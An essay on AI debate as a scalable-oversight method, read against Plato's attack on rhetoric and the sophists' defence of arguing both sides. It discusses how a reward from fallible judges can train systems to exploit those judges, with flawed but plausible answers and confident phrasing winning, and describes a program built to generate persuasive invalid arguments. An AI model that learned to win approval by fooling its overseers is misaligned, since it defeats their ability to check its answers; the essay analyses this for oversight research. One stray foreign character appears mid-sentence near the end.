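# Rhetoric, philosophy and AI debate: what the Greek dispute over persuasion says about supervising AI by argument

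## AI debate and the Greek dispute over persuasion

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which wins. Developers can use the verdicts as a training reward, so that the systems learn to win debates. The method works only if the system arguing for the correct answer usually wins.

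Greek writers of the fifth and fourth centuries BC disagreed about what a contest of speeches before a non-expert audience tends to reward, a question that anyone who wants to train AI systems by debate also needs to answer. In Athens, large crowds of ordinary citizens settled lawsuits and public policy after listening to rival speeches, and some people made a living by teaching others to speak well. Plato thought that a speaker could win over such a crowd without teaching it anything. The teachers of speaking and their heirs defended their trade. Aristotle, Plato's student, held that truth has a natural advantage when someone argues it well.

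### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Some AI mistakes are easy to catch. In February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which was false and easy to look up. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* moves from such errors to a worry about answers that nobody on hand can check, because the system has become better at the task than its users. Researchers call the search for ways around this problem "scalable oversight".

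How hard it is to supervise an AI system depends on what the supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture or picking up a block, and the system learns by imitation. For other tasks, a person can only recognise success. Irving and colleagues give the example of a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. No human could show the robot how to move its joints, but a human can tell a good flip from a bad one. Developers train systems for such tasks on human approval. The system makes several attempts, people say which they prefer, and a second model learns to predict those preferences. The system is then trained using rewards from the second model, which are high for whatever it predicts people would like. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and chatbot developers rely on it heavily.

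The reward depends on what the rater thinks of the answer, so it fairly reflects quality only when raters can see how good the answer is. If a flaw is too subtle for them to notice, a flawed answer that looks right earns as much reward as a sound one, and more if the sound answer looks worse. Hiring more raters reduces the effect of careless mistakes but does not correct an error that all of them make.

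An obvious fix is to train a second system to point out flaws in the first one's answers. But the criticism may also be wrong in a way the rater cannot see, so something has to criticise the criticism, and so on. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural limit of this regress, with answers, objections and replies continuing until the judge has enough information to decide.

### How a debate runs

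In the simplest version, both systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and follows an instruction for picking the winner, such as choosing the system that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and each system tries to maximise its chance of winning.

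Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer, then towards Alice when she points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge changes sides again. The judge might have felt sure each time before the next statement overturned the verdict, so the judge's confidence is a poor signal for when to stop. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns.

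The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything there is to say about Bali and Alaska. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she should lose, because she would have conceded that Bob's answer beat hers. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural in human discussion, where people learn from each other as they go, but they are describing two fully trained opponents that already have their best arguments ready. After training, the system can even answer the question without a debate. The hope is that training has taught it to give answers that would have held up against an opponent.

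All of this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which is an empirical claim about judges and debaters. In the first test, a very small one, the judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, each trying to convince the judge of its own answer. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could reveal whichever pixels they liked but could not fake any, and the result depends heavily on that restriction. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden.

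Researchers usually test whether the opponent contributes anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the same judge. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores about 50%. In one experiment at the AI company Anthropic, the debaters answered comprehension questions about a science fiction story and the judge was a less informed model. Quanta Magazine reports that such judges were right 76% of the time when the researchers trained the debaters to be persuasive, compared with 54% in the tests without debate.

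That is a large difference, but the debaters' advantage over the judge was that they had read something the judge had not. Geoffrey Irving told the magazine that other tasks, such as working out how to wire a house, may involve a different kind of advantage. Debaters may find it harder to help a judge who reasons less well than they do than one who has read less, because they can quote a passage but cannot give the judge the ability to follow a difficult argument.

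### Juries, assemblies and teachers of speaking

In democratic Athens, large groups of citizens made the most important decisions. Any adult male citizen could attend the assembly, where several thousand people heard speeches on war, taxes and alliances and then voted. In the courts, a jury of several hundred citizens, picked by lot, heard the accuser and the defendant, who usually spoke for themselves, and then voted. No professional judge instructed the jurors on the law, and nobody expected them to know the subject of the case beforehand.

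Under such a system a good speech could save a person's property or life, so people paid to learn how to give one. Their teachers were the sophists, many of whom travelled from city to city. Protagoras and Gorgias are the most famous. The word "sophist" later became an insult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003) traces this change to Plato's attacks and existing popular hostility. Socrates, Plato's teacher and the main speaker in most of his dialogues, faced the same hostility. An Athenian jury condemned him to death in 399 BC, partly because people suspected him of being a sophist, someone who makes the weaker argument the stronger and teaches others to do it.

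Rhetoric is the art of persuasive speech. Modern scholars use the term much more broadly. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which applies the study of rhetoric to the training of language models, mentions branches of the field that find persuasion in objects, surroundings and other species. The Greek dispute was about rhetoric in a narrower sense, usually a continuous speech to an audience that then decides. Dialectic is argument by question and answer between two people, in which the questioner can move on only when the answerer has agreed to the last step.

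Plato's *Ion* shows the difference in practice. Ion is a prize-winning reciter of Homer who also claims to be an expert on what Homer means. Socrates never lets him perform, but gets him to agree to a series of claims, one at a time, and then shows that they conflict. Ion says that he can explain Homer but no other poet, and also that Homer speaks better than the others on the subjects they share, such as war. But recognizing a good speaker on a subject takes the same knowledge as recognizing a bad one, so Ion should be able to explain the other poets too. He could have avoided this problem if Socrates had let him perform instead of answering questions.

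AI debate mixes dialectic and rhetoric. The debaters answer each other in short turns, as in dialectic, but they aim to win a third party's vote, as in rhetoric, and neither needs the other's agreement to continue.

### The "ancient quarrel"

The phrase "ancient quarrel", which writers often apply to philosophy and rhetoric, comes from Plato's *Republic* (607b), where the quarrel is between philosophy and poetry. Socrates has been arguing that a well-run city should not admit most poets, and he quotes insults that poets had supposedly aimed at philosophers, including a line about a "yelping bitch shrieking at her master". Nobody knows who wrote these lines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry*, though they seem to come from lyric poetry and comedy. Plato also seems to have been the first to describe the conflict in such sweeping terms,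 so the quarrel may have been less ancient than he made it sound.

Plato gives some support for extending the phrase. In the *Gorgias* (502c), Socrates calls poetry a kind of rhetoric, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the quarrel with rhetoric as a "related" one. The dispute itself was real. Halliwell, a scholar of Greek literature, places it in Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, when people were only beginning to form clear ideas of what philosophy and rhetoric were.

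The dispute resumed in the centuries after Aristotle. *Rhetorik und Philosophie in hellenistischer Zeit und in Rom*, a modern history of it, singles out two of rhetoric's attackers. Critolaus, of Aristotle's school, denied that rhetoric was an art, and Charmadas, of Plato's Academy, used Plato to argue against it.

The Roman orator Cicero called the split between wisdom and eloquence a *discidium*, a tearing apart. *De philosophis et rhetoribus inter se aemulantibus*, a modern study written in Latin, compares his two accounts of how it happened. As a young man, Cicero believed that wise men had once governed cities by their eloquence, until glib, petty lawyers took control and drove them into private life. Later, in *De oratore*, he blamed Socrates. The idea of a rift between philosophy and rhetoric was thus well established by Cicero's time.

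### Speakers and debaters, crowds and judges

The Athenian roles carry over to AI debate fairly directly. The AI debater, like the Athenian speaker, argues one side while a rival argues the other. The judge, like the crowd, must decide while knowing less about the matter than those arguing. The reward for winning corresponds to the favourable vote.

The main difference is that an Athenian jury voted to settle a case, while a verdict in AI training is meant to change the speaker. If the loser in Athens spoke better the next time, that was a side effect. In training, each verdict adjusts the debater a little, and after many thousands the system has taken on whatever habits won, including any that worked because the judge was easy to fool. The nearest thing in Athens was probably the sophist's classroom, where a teacher could pass on what had pleased crowds, though much more slowly and less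 reliably.

Debate training also removes one unfairness of the Athenian system, in which a rich litigant could pay for speaking lessons and face an opponent who had never spoken in public. In AI debate the two sides are normally similar copies of one model, so neither starts out more eloquent. This helps the judge reach the truth only if arguing for the truth is an advantage between equally skilled debaters. Plato's complaint about crowds would apply even if both speakers were excellent.

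Socrates' argument with Ion raises a harder problem. If it takes knowledge of a subject to tell who speaks well about it, a judge without that knowledge is not qualified to pick the winner. Supporters of AI debate are betting that this is wrong, or at least that it stops being true when the other speaker can point out mistakes.

### Language models as sophists

Writers began comparing language models to sophists soon after ChatGPT appeared. Front Porch Republic's *Cyber-Sophistry, or How ChatGPT Unmasks the Emptiness of AI* (2023) discusses the chatbot alongside Plato's *Gorgias*, and includes a mock defence, in student slang, of sophistry as a tool that is good or bad depending on the speaker's intentions. Philosophers have since made the comparison more carefully. They almost always consider a single AI system trying to persuade an audience, as in consultancy.

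Clark and Bringsjord (2024), in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, go furthest and say that AI has brought the sophists back. For them, sophistry requires a persuader who knows that the argument they offer is, or could well be, invalid or based on a false premise. Their example has two premises: if milder punishments deter crime, the state should not use capital punishment, and milder punishments do not deter crime. It concludes that the state should use capital punishment. Many people would find this convincing, but the conclusion does not follow, because the first premise does not cover what the state should do if milder punishments fail to deter crime.

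Clark had already built a program to produce arguments of this kind, the "lying machine" of 2010. It represents its own beliefs, what its audience should believe if they reasoned correctly, and what they will probably believe given known human reasoning errors. A bad argument can succeed where the last two differ, and a debater that had learned to exploit its judge would rely on the same difference. But the lying machine faces no opponent, and a competent one could refute the capital punishment argument in a sentence.

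Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes rhetoric as changing people's views for practical ends without caring whether this helps them find the truth. He thinks the recommendation systems behind social media and shopping sites have already automated much of it, and he calls the result "digital rhetoric". He fears that AI assistants will extend it to nearly every decision a person makes. To counter this, he proposes assistants that ask questions like a good philosophy tutor, so that people reach judgments that would hold up under further questioning.

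This is close to the stopping rule in the holiday example, where the debate ends once no further statement would change the verdict. But Koralus insists that the questioner must also be seeking the truth, since a sophist can look much like a philosopher from the outside. AI debate drops that requirement. Each debater only has to try to win, and the contest between them is supposed to bring out the truth.

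In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna thinks AI is about as persuasive as humans in many contexts and finds some fears about AI persuasion overblown. His main worry is the political risk that a few powerful actors will come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. Adding a second AI to argue the other side does not obviously reduce this risk, because if both debaters are copies of one company's model, that company still supplies the arguments on both sides.

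*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, in *Philosophy & Technology*, bears most directly on the judge, although its abstract does not mention sophists. Its author expects AI to become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful, and argues that this would undermine the beliefs people form by listening to arguments. If a system can make a convincing case for anything, its success in convincing someone is very weak evidence that the case is right. A judge in a consultancy is already in that position. In a debate, the winning case has at least survived an equally capable opponent, but how strongly that supports the case depends on whether a judge who does not know the subject can understand the opponent's objections.

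## Plato's charge: persuading a crowd is not teaching it

Plato doubted that people who do not know a subject can follow objections well enough to choose between two speakers. He made his fullest case in the *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC in which Socrates questions three defenders of public speaking in turn: Gorgias, his student Polus, and Callicles, an Athenian with political ambitions. Passages in the *Republic* and the *Theaetetus* add to the case.

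Plato's charge contains three claims, and a reader can accept any one without the others. The first is that judges without knowledge cannot tell which speaker has it. The second is that a speaker who is rewarded for pleasing a crowd comes to resemble it. The third is that a crowd can reach the correct verdict and still know nothing about the matter. Each claim may look different when a competent opponent can answer back, as in AI debate, although Plato did consider opponents, since his doctor and cook argue against each other.

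### Two kinds of persuasion

Gorgias defines rhetoric as the ability to persuade juries, councils and assemblies. He promises that anyone with this ability will have the doctor as a slave, and that the businessman will make money for the speaker (W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation, on Perseus). Socrates points out that a teacher of arithmetic also persuades pupils about numbers, and asks what is special about rhetoric's sort of persuasion. Gorgias answers that he means the sort used in courts and public meetings, about right and wrong.

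Socrates then distinguishes learning something from coming to believe it, because a belief can be false but knowledge cannot. Persuasion can produce either knowledge or mere belief. A speaker in court produces only belief, he argues, because nobody could teach so many people about such important matters in so short a time. Gorgias agrees to every step (454c–455a).

The last step in the argument is practical. Dow (2024), in *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias?*, reads Socrates as criticizing the job of addressing large gatherings of people who lack knowledge, in settings that leave no time to teach them. On this reading, Socrates does not object in principle to long speeches elsewhere, or even to a persuasive speech to a crowd of experts. The judge in an AI debate may be one person with a written transcript and plenty of time to read it, so this argument applies only weakly there, though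 Plato's other arguments do not depend on a shortage of time.

Socrates also thinks that a city should not ask speakers for technical advice. When it builds walls or harbours, it should listen to master builders. Gorgias replies that Athens got its harbours and walls on the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, who were politicians, not craftsmen. Socrates can hardly deny this, since he himself heard Pericles argue for one of the walls. The two men agree that Athens listens to speakers on such matters, but disagree about whether this is a good thing.

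### The speaker beats the doctor

Gorgias offers two proofs of his power (456b–c). He says he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused to take medicine or be cut or burned, and has persuaded them when his brother could not. He also says that if a speaker and a doctor competed before any city's assembly for the post of physician, the speaker would get it.

At the bedside, the speaker and the doctor want the same thing, and the patient accepts treatment that he presumably needs. But in the assembly, the speaker uses the same skill to take the doctor's job. Someone defending rhetoric could have relied heavily on the bedside example, but Socrates attacks the assembly example.

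His argument (459a–c) starts from Gorgias's claim to be more convincing than a doctor in front of a crowd. "A crowd" here means people who do not know medicine, because Gorgias admits that he would not out-argue a doctor among those who do. Since Gorgias does not know medicine either, a person ignorant of a subject is more convincing than an expert when the listeners are also ignorant. The same goes for every other subject, and the speaker never has to learn any of them. As Plato has Socrates put it, he needs only some device that makes him seem to the ignorant to know better than the experts. Gorgias does not mind this, and asks whether it isn't very convenient to become a match for all the professionals by learning only this one art.

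Socrates proves less than he seems to, because his argument assumes that an assembly would choose a persuasive speaker over a real doctor. He takes this premise from Gorgias, who was boasting in front of possible students in a stretch of the dialogue that Barney, in *Gorgias' Defense*, calls the "Advertisement". If assemblies usually picked the real doctor, the argument would fail.

The *Republic* gives a reason to think the boast might be true. Plato compares the city to a ship whose owner is big and strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over who gets to steer, though none of them has learned navigation and they insist that it can't be taught. They admire whoever is best at persuading or forcing the owner to hand over the helm, and call him a navigator. They dismiss the true pilot, who studies the seasons, the winds and the stars, as a useless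 stargazer.

These sailors lack knowledge of navigation and, worse, do not know what such knowledge would look like, so they count the signs of it against the one man who has it. If judges are like this, they will do worse than chance. In another dialogue, the *Charmides*, Plato takes up the general question of whether a layman can test an expert.

### Cookery and medicine

When Polus takes over from Gorgias, he asks Socrates what he thinks rhetoric is. Socrates calls it a knack for giving pleasure rather than an art, and a branch of flattery (463a–466a). He objects that flattery aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best, and that the people who practise it cannot explain the nature of what they offer or why it works. He then says that self-adornment is to gymnastics as sophistry is to legislation, and that cookery is to medicine as rhetoric is to justice.

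| What it looks after | Genuine art | Flattering imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Gymnastics | Self-adornment |
| Body | Medicine | Cookery |
| Soul | Legislation | Sophistry |
| Soul | Justice | Rhetoric |

Self-adornment uses colour, polish and clothes to give people a borrowed beauty, so they neglect the beauty that comes from exercise. Cookery pretends to know which foods are good for the body. Plato has Socrates say that a doctor would starve to death if he had to compete with a cook before boys, or before men as foolish as boys, over which of them understood food.

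Most adults can tell a good dinner from a good medicine. Socrates explains that they can because the soul supervises the body and makes the distinction. If the body had to judge by how much pleasure each one gave it, everything would be jumbled together. The most worrying part of the comparison is that a listener has no such supervisor for speeches, because the soul that the speaker flatters also has to judge the speech.

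### The doctor on trial

Later in the dialogue, Callicles warns Socrates that some worthless accuser could drag him into court. Socrates agrees and says he would be like a doctor on trial before a jury of children, with a cook as prosecutor (521e–522a). The cook would tell the children that the doctor has hurt them all by cutting and burning them, giving them bitter drinks and making them go hungry and thirsty, while the cook has always given them plenty of nice things to eat. If the doctor told the truth, "All this I did, my boys, for your health," Socrates says the children would make a tremendous outcry.

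This trial is a problem for anyone who expects an opponent to make up for the judges' ignorance. The doctor knows the subject and gives a true reply to the accusation, but he would probably lose even if he were a better speaker. Most of what the cook says is also true, and the children can confirm it because they remember that the drinks were bitter. But they have no way to check whether the drinks did them good, and the doctor's whole defence depends on that claim.

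Experience might not correct them either. In a related passage, Plato's Socrates describes people who fall ill after years of rich food. Out of ignorance, they blame whoever is advising them when the illness arrives and go on praising those who fed them. Judges can learn from bad outcomes only if the outcomes follow soon enough and clearly enough for the judges to see the cause.

Still, Plato's contest is unfair to the doctor in ways that AI debate does not have to copy. The jurors are children who want sweets, and they make enough noise to end the argument. The doctor gets only one sentence. He does not question the cook about stomach aches, or point to a boy who took the medicine last month and whose recovery the other children could see for themselves.

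Plato's contests also set someone who knows the subject against someone who speaks well. In AI debate both sides can speak well, and Gorgias' bedside story suggests that this could matter a great deal. The patients in it knew no medicine, yet they accepted the right treatment once a good speaker argued for it. The claim that ignorant judges cannot tell who knows therefore seems most secure where the judges can check none of the evidence for the truth. It is much weaker where a skilled opponent can show them something they can check.

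### Many witnesses or one

Instead of letting a crowd decide, Socrates tries to win the agreement of the person he is arguing with. Polus has argued that a wrongdoer can be happy, citing Archelaus, who took the throne of Macedon by murder, and Polus thinks everyone would agree. Socrates replies that this is how people refute each other in court, where the side with more witnesses, and more respectable ones, is thought to have won. Polus could call the general Nicias, the whole family of Pericles and almost everyone else in Athens as witnesses. But false witnesses sometimes defeat an innocent man, so Socrates considers the method worthless for finding the truth. He wants Polus himself as his only witness, and thinks he will have achieved nothing unless Polus agrees.

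Polus suggests asking the others present, and Socrates jokes that he is no good at taking votes. The year before, as a member of the Council, he had to put a question to the vote, and people laughed at him because he didn't know the procedure. He tells Polus that he knows how to take the vote of the man he is talking to, and that he has nothing to say to the multitude (471e–474b).

AI debate is closer to a court case than to a conversation on Socrates' terms, because a third party gives the verdict. Socrates' complaint about counting witnesses does not apply, because the judge weighs two arguments. But a debater can win with a claim that its opponent recognizes as false, as long as the judge believes it, which could not happen in such a conversation.

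On the other hand, the less able someone is to object, the less their agreement shows. Socrates says something like this to Callicles when he tells him that a good tester needs knowledge, goodwill and frankness. He says that many people lack the knowledge, others do not care enough about him to tell him the truth, and Gorgias and Polus are too bashful. An AI opponent could have the knowledge and would have a strong incentive to attack, but it would have no goodwill, since it would attack a true answer as hard as a false one.

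Socrates does not always meet his own standard, which is to win over the person he is arguing with, the only witness he counts. Towards the end, Callicles says that Socrates somehow seems to be right but that he, like most people, does not quite believe him.

### What the crowd does to the speaker

Socrates blames this resistance on love. Earlier he teased Callicles for being in love with both Demos, a young man famous for his beauty, and the *demos*, the Athenian people. Anyone who wants the people's affection, and the power that comes with it, has to become like them (513a–c). Socrates says Callicles must be "no mere imitator, but essentially like them", because people enjoy speeches that suit their own character and dislike those that suit strangers.

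Gorgias promised his students mastery over the crowd, but according to Socrates, they gain it by letting the crowd decide what sort of people they are.

In the *Republic*, Socrates makes the same accusation against the sophists (493a–d). He says they teach only the opinions that the multitude already holds, and call this wisdom. He compares the sophist to the keeper of a "great strong beast" (Paul Shorey's translation, on the classics site Contextus). The keeper learns how to approach the animal and where to touch it, what makes it savage or gentle, what its noises mean and which sounds will calm or enrage it. After years of living with it, he turns what he has learned into a system and begins to teach it. He calls whatever pleases the beast good and whatever annoys it bad, and he has no other account of what the words mean.

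The keeper does know the animal, and his predictions about it are presumably accurate. The model that predicts people's preferences in chatbot training contains much the same kind of information. It can predict those preferences very well and still contain nothing about whether the preferred answers are true.

Just before the passage about the beast, Plato has Socrates say that the public itself is the chief sophist corrupting the young, rather than a few private sophists. The public sits together in assemblies, courts, theatres and army camps, and shouts excessive praise and blame until the rocks echo and double the noise. This trains people of all ages to be what the crowd would like them to be, without anyone having to plan it.

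An opponent might not prevent this. Athenian speakers already had rivals, and two keepers competing for the favour of one beast would probably both study it harder. They would learn something better from the rivalry only if the beast hated finding out it had been fooled. Similarly, AI debaters will learn to avoid exposable errors only if the judge reliably turns against a debater caught in one. How much damage the reward does therefore depends largely on how well the judge can tell who is right. But even a judge who usually picks the right winner may favour confident phrasing, and both debaters will then learn to use it.

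Plato allows for an exception. Socrates says there could be a noble kind of rhetoric, in which the speaker tries to make the citizens' souls as good as possible and says what is best, whether or not they enjoy hearing it. But he says Callicles has never seen it, and Callicles cannot name a living speaker who practises it. Callicles instead proposes Themistocles, Cimon, Miltiades and Pericles from the past. Socrates rejects them all, partly because he thinks the Athenians would not have thrown them out if they had used the genuine art.

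This is an odd thing for Socrates to say, because he also claims to be one of the few Athenians, perhaps the only one, who attempts the true art of politics, and he expects the Athenians to put him to death. That leaves it unclear whether the true art protects the person who practises it. Dow's reading may ease the difficulty. He argues that by "true politics" and "good rhetoric" Socrates means his own small-scale philosophical conversations, and a man who improves people one at a time will not have reached most of the jurors who try him. But on this reading there is no good way of speaking to a crowd, at least in any real city.

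### A correct verdict without knowledge

In the *Theaetetus*, Plato considers a jury that, unlike the crowds discussed so far, gets the answer right (201a–c). Theaetetus, a young mathematician, has proposed that knowledge is simply true opinion. Socrates tells him that the whole profession of orators and lawyers proves him wrong.

Suppose someone has been robbed, there were no eyewitnesses, and the case goes to an Athenian court, where a water-clock limits the speeches. In Fowler's translation, also on Perseus, Socrates asks whether any teacher is clever enough to teach the jurors what happened in the time the clock allows. Theaetetus thinks not, although a speaker could persuade them. If the speaker persuades them of what really happened, they vote correctly and hold a true opinion, but they still do not know what happened. True opinion and knowledge must therefore be different.

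Socrates gives two reasons why the jurors lack knowledge, and they seem to conflict. He says there was too little time, which implies that a longer trial could have given them knowledge. But he also says that only an eyewitness can know about the robbery, which implies that no trial could. The scholar Myles Burnyeat considered this a paradox. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, thinks that it disappears if the two reasons apply to different facts, since some things can be known only by seeing them and others can be learned in other ways. He also suggests that in both seeing and learning, people get things right through an ability of their own. People swayed by a skilled speaker are passive, and if they end up with the truth, the credit belongs to the speaker.

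A developer could reasonably accept a judge that was always right without knowing why, since training only needs correct verdicts. But it is hard to find out whether a judge is always right when nobody has the answers to check against. If the jurors believed the truth only because a skilled speaker told it to them, they would probably have believed a skilled speaker's lie too, so their correct verdict is poor evidence about how they will vote next time.

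An opponent seems to help more here than against the cook. A juror who compares two accounts of the robbery and works out that one cannot be right is using their own reasoning. Debaters can sometimes also let the judge see evidence directly, as an eyewitness would, by revealing part of a picture or quoting a passage from a story. But on many questions, as with the robbery, the judge has to take somebody's word for what happened.

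Even a judge who followed every step of an argument might not satisfy Plato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* explains that, by the end of the dialogue, Socrates has rejected three definitions of knowledge: perception, correct opinion, and correct opinion supported by an account. He offers no other definition. AI debate can be useful without meeting so strict a standard.

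### Did Plato argue fairly?

Critics have long complained that Socrates uses rhetoric to attack rhetoric in the *Gorgias*. He tells Polus to keep his answers short and then gives a long speech about cookery. He admits that this may be absurd, but says that Polus did not understand him when he was brief. He adds that Polus may also speak at length if Socrates cannot follow a short answer.

Polus has a more serious grievance about how Socrates beat Gorgias. Gorgias had said that some students misuse rhetoric. Socrates then asked whether students of rhetoric need to know what justice is, and Gorgias said he would teach it to any who did not. Socrates holds that anyone who has learned what is just is a just person, as anyone who has learned building is a builder. On that view, Gorgias' students could never misuse rhetoric, so Gorgias had contradicted himself. Polus protests that Gorgias said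 he would teach justice only because he was ashamed to admit in front of everyone that he could not. If Polus is right, Socrates relied on the audience to win, much as a speaker in court might.

Socrates replies that Polus may take back anything he thinks Gorgias wrongly conceded, an offer litigants do not make. He later partly admits the point when he tells Callicles that Gorgias and Polus were too bashful to test him properly.

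Dow's reading gives Socrates a broader defence. If Socrates objects only to the job of persuading ignorant crowds, he can make long speeches to a few companions without contradicting himself. Other interpreters, including the ancient commentator Olympiodorus, think Socrates approves of a reformed kind of public oratory. This would also clear him of inconsistency, but would make his attack much milder.

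Neither defence gives much support to the story of the cook and the doctor, which is a comparison and contains no evidence about how real juries vote. A reader who finishes it sure that crowds prefer cooks has been persuaded by a skilled writer in a short time, which is roughly what Socrates says happens to juries in court.

The other common complaint is that Plato gave Gorgias a weak defence so that Socrates could refute it. Gorgias compares rhetoric to boxing (456c–457c). If a trained boxer goes home and hits his father, nobody hates the trainer or drives him out of the city. The trainer taught the skill for proper use, and the boxer is to blame for misusing it. In the same way, he argues, people should blame the dishonest speaker, not his teacher.

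Barney agrees that this is inadequate, and thinks Plato meant it to be funny. Boxers who beat up their parents are extremely rare, whereas people misuse rhetoric so often that Gorgias brings up the subject before anyone has accused him. He has also just promised his students that they will be able to enslave doctors, so his remarks about fair use sound like a disclaimer on an exaggerated promise. Barney adds an example from the *Republic*, that it is wrong to return borrowed weapons to a friend who has gone mad, even though returning them gives him no new reason to hurt anyone. John Beversluis, who wrote a book defending the people Socrates refutes, says that a teacher who has urged his students to behave well has done all that anyone can expect, but Barney answers that Plato mentions no such urging.

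Plato had some basis for the view of rhetoric he gives Gorgias. Shaw (2024), in *Gorgias of Leontini and Plato's Gorgias*, traces much of it to the real Gorgias' surviving works. In the *Encomium of Helen*, Gorgias calls speech a mighty ruler and compares its effect on the soul to that of drugs on the body. He argues that Helen of Troy therefore deserves no blame if someone talked her into leaving home. His writings are so playful that nobody can be sure he meant this, and Shaw claims only that Gorgias expressed such ideas and that Plato took them seriously.

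Barney also points out that a better answer about misuse would not have answered Plato, because he objects to rhetoric itself, even when the speaker is honest. Isocrates and Aristotle later reused a tidier version of Gorgias' defence, and she thinks they deliberately misread Plato as complaining only about rhetoric's bad effects.

But Plato's Gorgias never tries a stronger defence, which is that a crowd might judge better after hearing two skilled speakers oppose each other. He talks instead about what one skilled speaker can do to a crowd, and about who is to blame when that speaker does harm.

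## The defence of arguing both sides: sophists, Isocrates and Cicero

Plato's comparisons work best where somebody has the knowledge that the crowd lacks. If an assembly appoints a smooth talker as its physician, any real doctor can explain the mistake. But the Athenian assembly also had to decide whether to fight a war or how harshly to punish a rebellious ally, and it is much less obvious who the expert on those questions would be. Those who defended arguing both sides thought that nobody had certain knowledge of such things, and that citizens had no better method than comparing the best case for each course.

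If that is right, a judge who doesn't know the answer is in much the same position as everyone else, and Plato's complaint about ignorant crowds is much weaker. But it is also harder to say what it would mean for the crowd to be wrong.

### Two arguments on every matter

According to the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, Protagoras (about 490–420 BC) was the first to say that there are two opposed arguments on every matter. The Roman philosopher Seneca attributes a stronger claim to him, that one can argue either side of any question equally well, including the question of whether this is so. The difference matters for debate because the first claim allows one argument to be far better than the other, and a judge who hears both can then pick the better one. If both were always equally good, hearing them would not help the judge decide.

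Seneca wrote nearly five centuries after Protagoras died, and Diogenes more than six. *III. Protagoras*, a collection of translated ancient reports, also includes Aristotle's comment on the promise to make the weaker argument the stronger. Aristotle thought this meant passing off something that only seems probable as really probable, and that people were right to be disgusted. But Protagoras may have innocently meant helping people who have a good case but argue it badly, if the "weaker" argument is the one that people find less convincing at first. Too little of his writing survives to settle which he meant.

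In another story from the collection, an athlete accidentally killed a man with a javelin, and Pericles spent a whole day discussing with Protagoras whether the javelin, the thrower or the judges of the contest were strictly responsible. The story comes from Pericles' son Xanthippus, who was on bad terms with his father and thought he had wasted the day. But a court might have had to decide this question, and the obvious answer, that the thrower was responsible, could easily be unfair to him.

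Antiphon, another speechwriter of the period, wrote opposing speeches about a very similar accident, in which a javelin kills a boy. Barney calls the speeches inconclusive by design. Antiphon gives no verdict, and reading both sides will probably make a confident reader less sure of the answer.

### Did the sophists aim to persuade?

Most of what people believe about the sophists comes from their opponents. Wolfsdorf (2015), in *Sophistic Method and Practice*, blames much of the difficulty in studying them on Plato, who took over the word "sophist" and criticized the men he applied it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020) counts fewer than ten authentic fragments of Protagoras and considers most or all of the ancient reports polemical. Aristotle and many later writers seem to have depended on Plato's discussions, so their agreement with him provides little independent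 support. Gorgias is better documented, since two of his speeches survive whole.

Scholars disagree about what the sophists were trying to do. *Thought* (2023), part of a Cambridge volume edited by Billings and Moore, treats effective public speaking as a central interest that the major sophists shared. In *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza*, a Polish study, Łapiński (2025) reads Gorgias's rhetoric as an art whose goal is persuasion. Fredal (2008), by contrast, summarizes research that found the sophists' interests were wide and varied greatly from one man to the next. The classicist Michael Gagarin also declines to call rhetoric their most essential trait, and in 2001 he argued that persuasion was only one goal of their speeches, and not the most important.

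In *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, Clark and Bringsjord reply that the word "one" concedes their point, because even a defender of the sophists admits that the sophists wanted to persuade. This reply is weak because many people want both to persuade and to be right, and Clark and Bringsjord had set out to show that the sophists did not care whether their conclusions were true. They also cite Protagoras' pride in his skill at verbal combat, but Plato wrote the words in which he expresses it.

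Antiphon's paired speeches seem to support Gagarin, since someone who writes speeches for both sides of a case and nothing more is not trying to win it. The speeches may still have been practice for winning other cases. In AI debate, the闭 closest equivalent to Antiphon is the developer who sets up the debate and can want the truth even though each debater argues only to win.

### "Better" in place of "truer"

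Plato also wrote the fullest statement of Protagoras' philosophy. In the *Theaetetus* (166d–167d), Socrates speaks on behalf of the dead sophist, who had claimed that man is the measure of all things. Food tastes bitter to a sick man and pleasant to a healthy one, and neither is mistaken about how it tastes to him. A doctor treats the sick man with drugs, rather than refuting him, so that the food tastes good to him. A teacher uses words to change people in the same way. Plato has Protagoras call the resulting opinions "better than the others, but in no wise truer".

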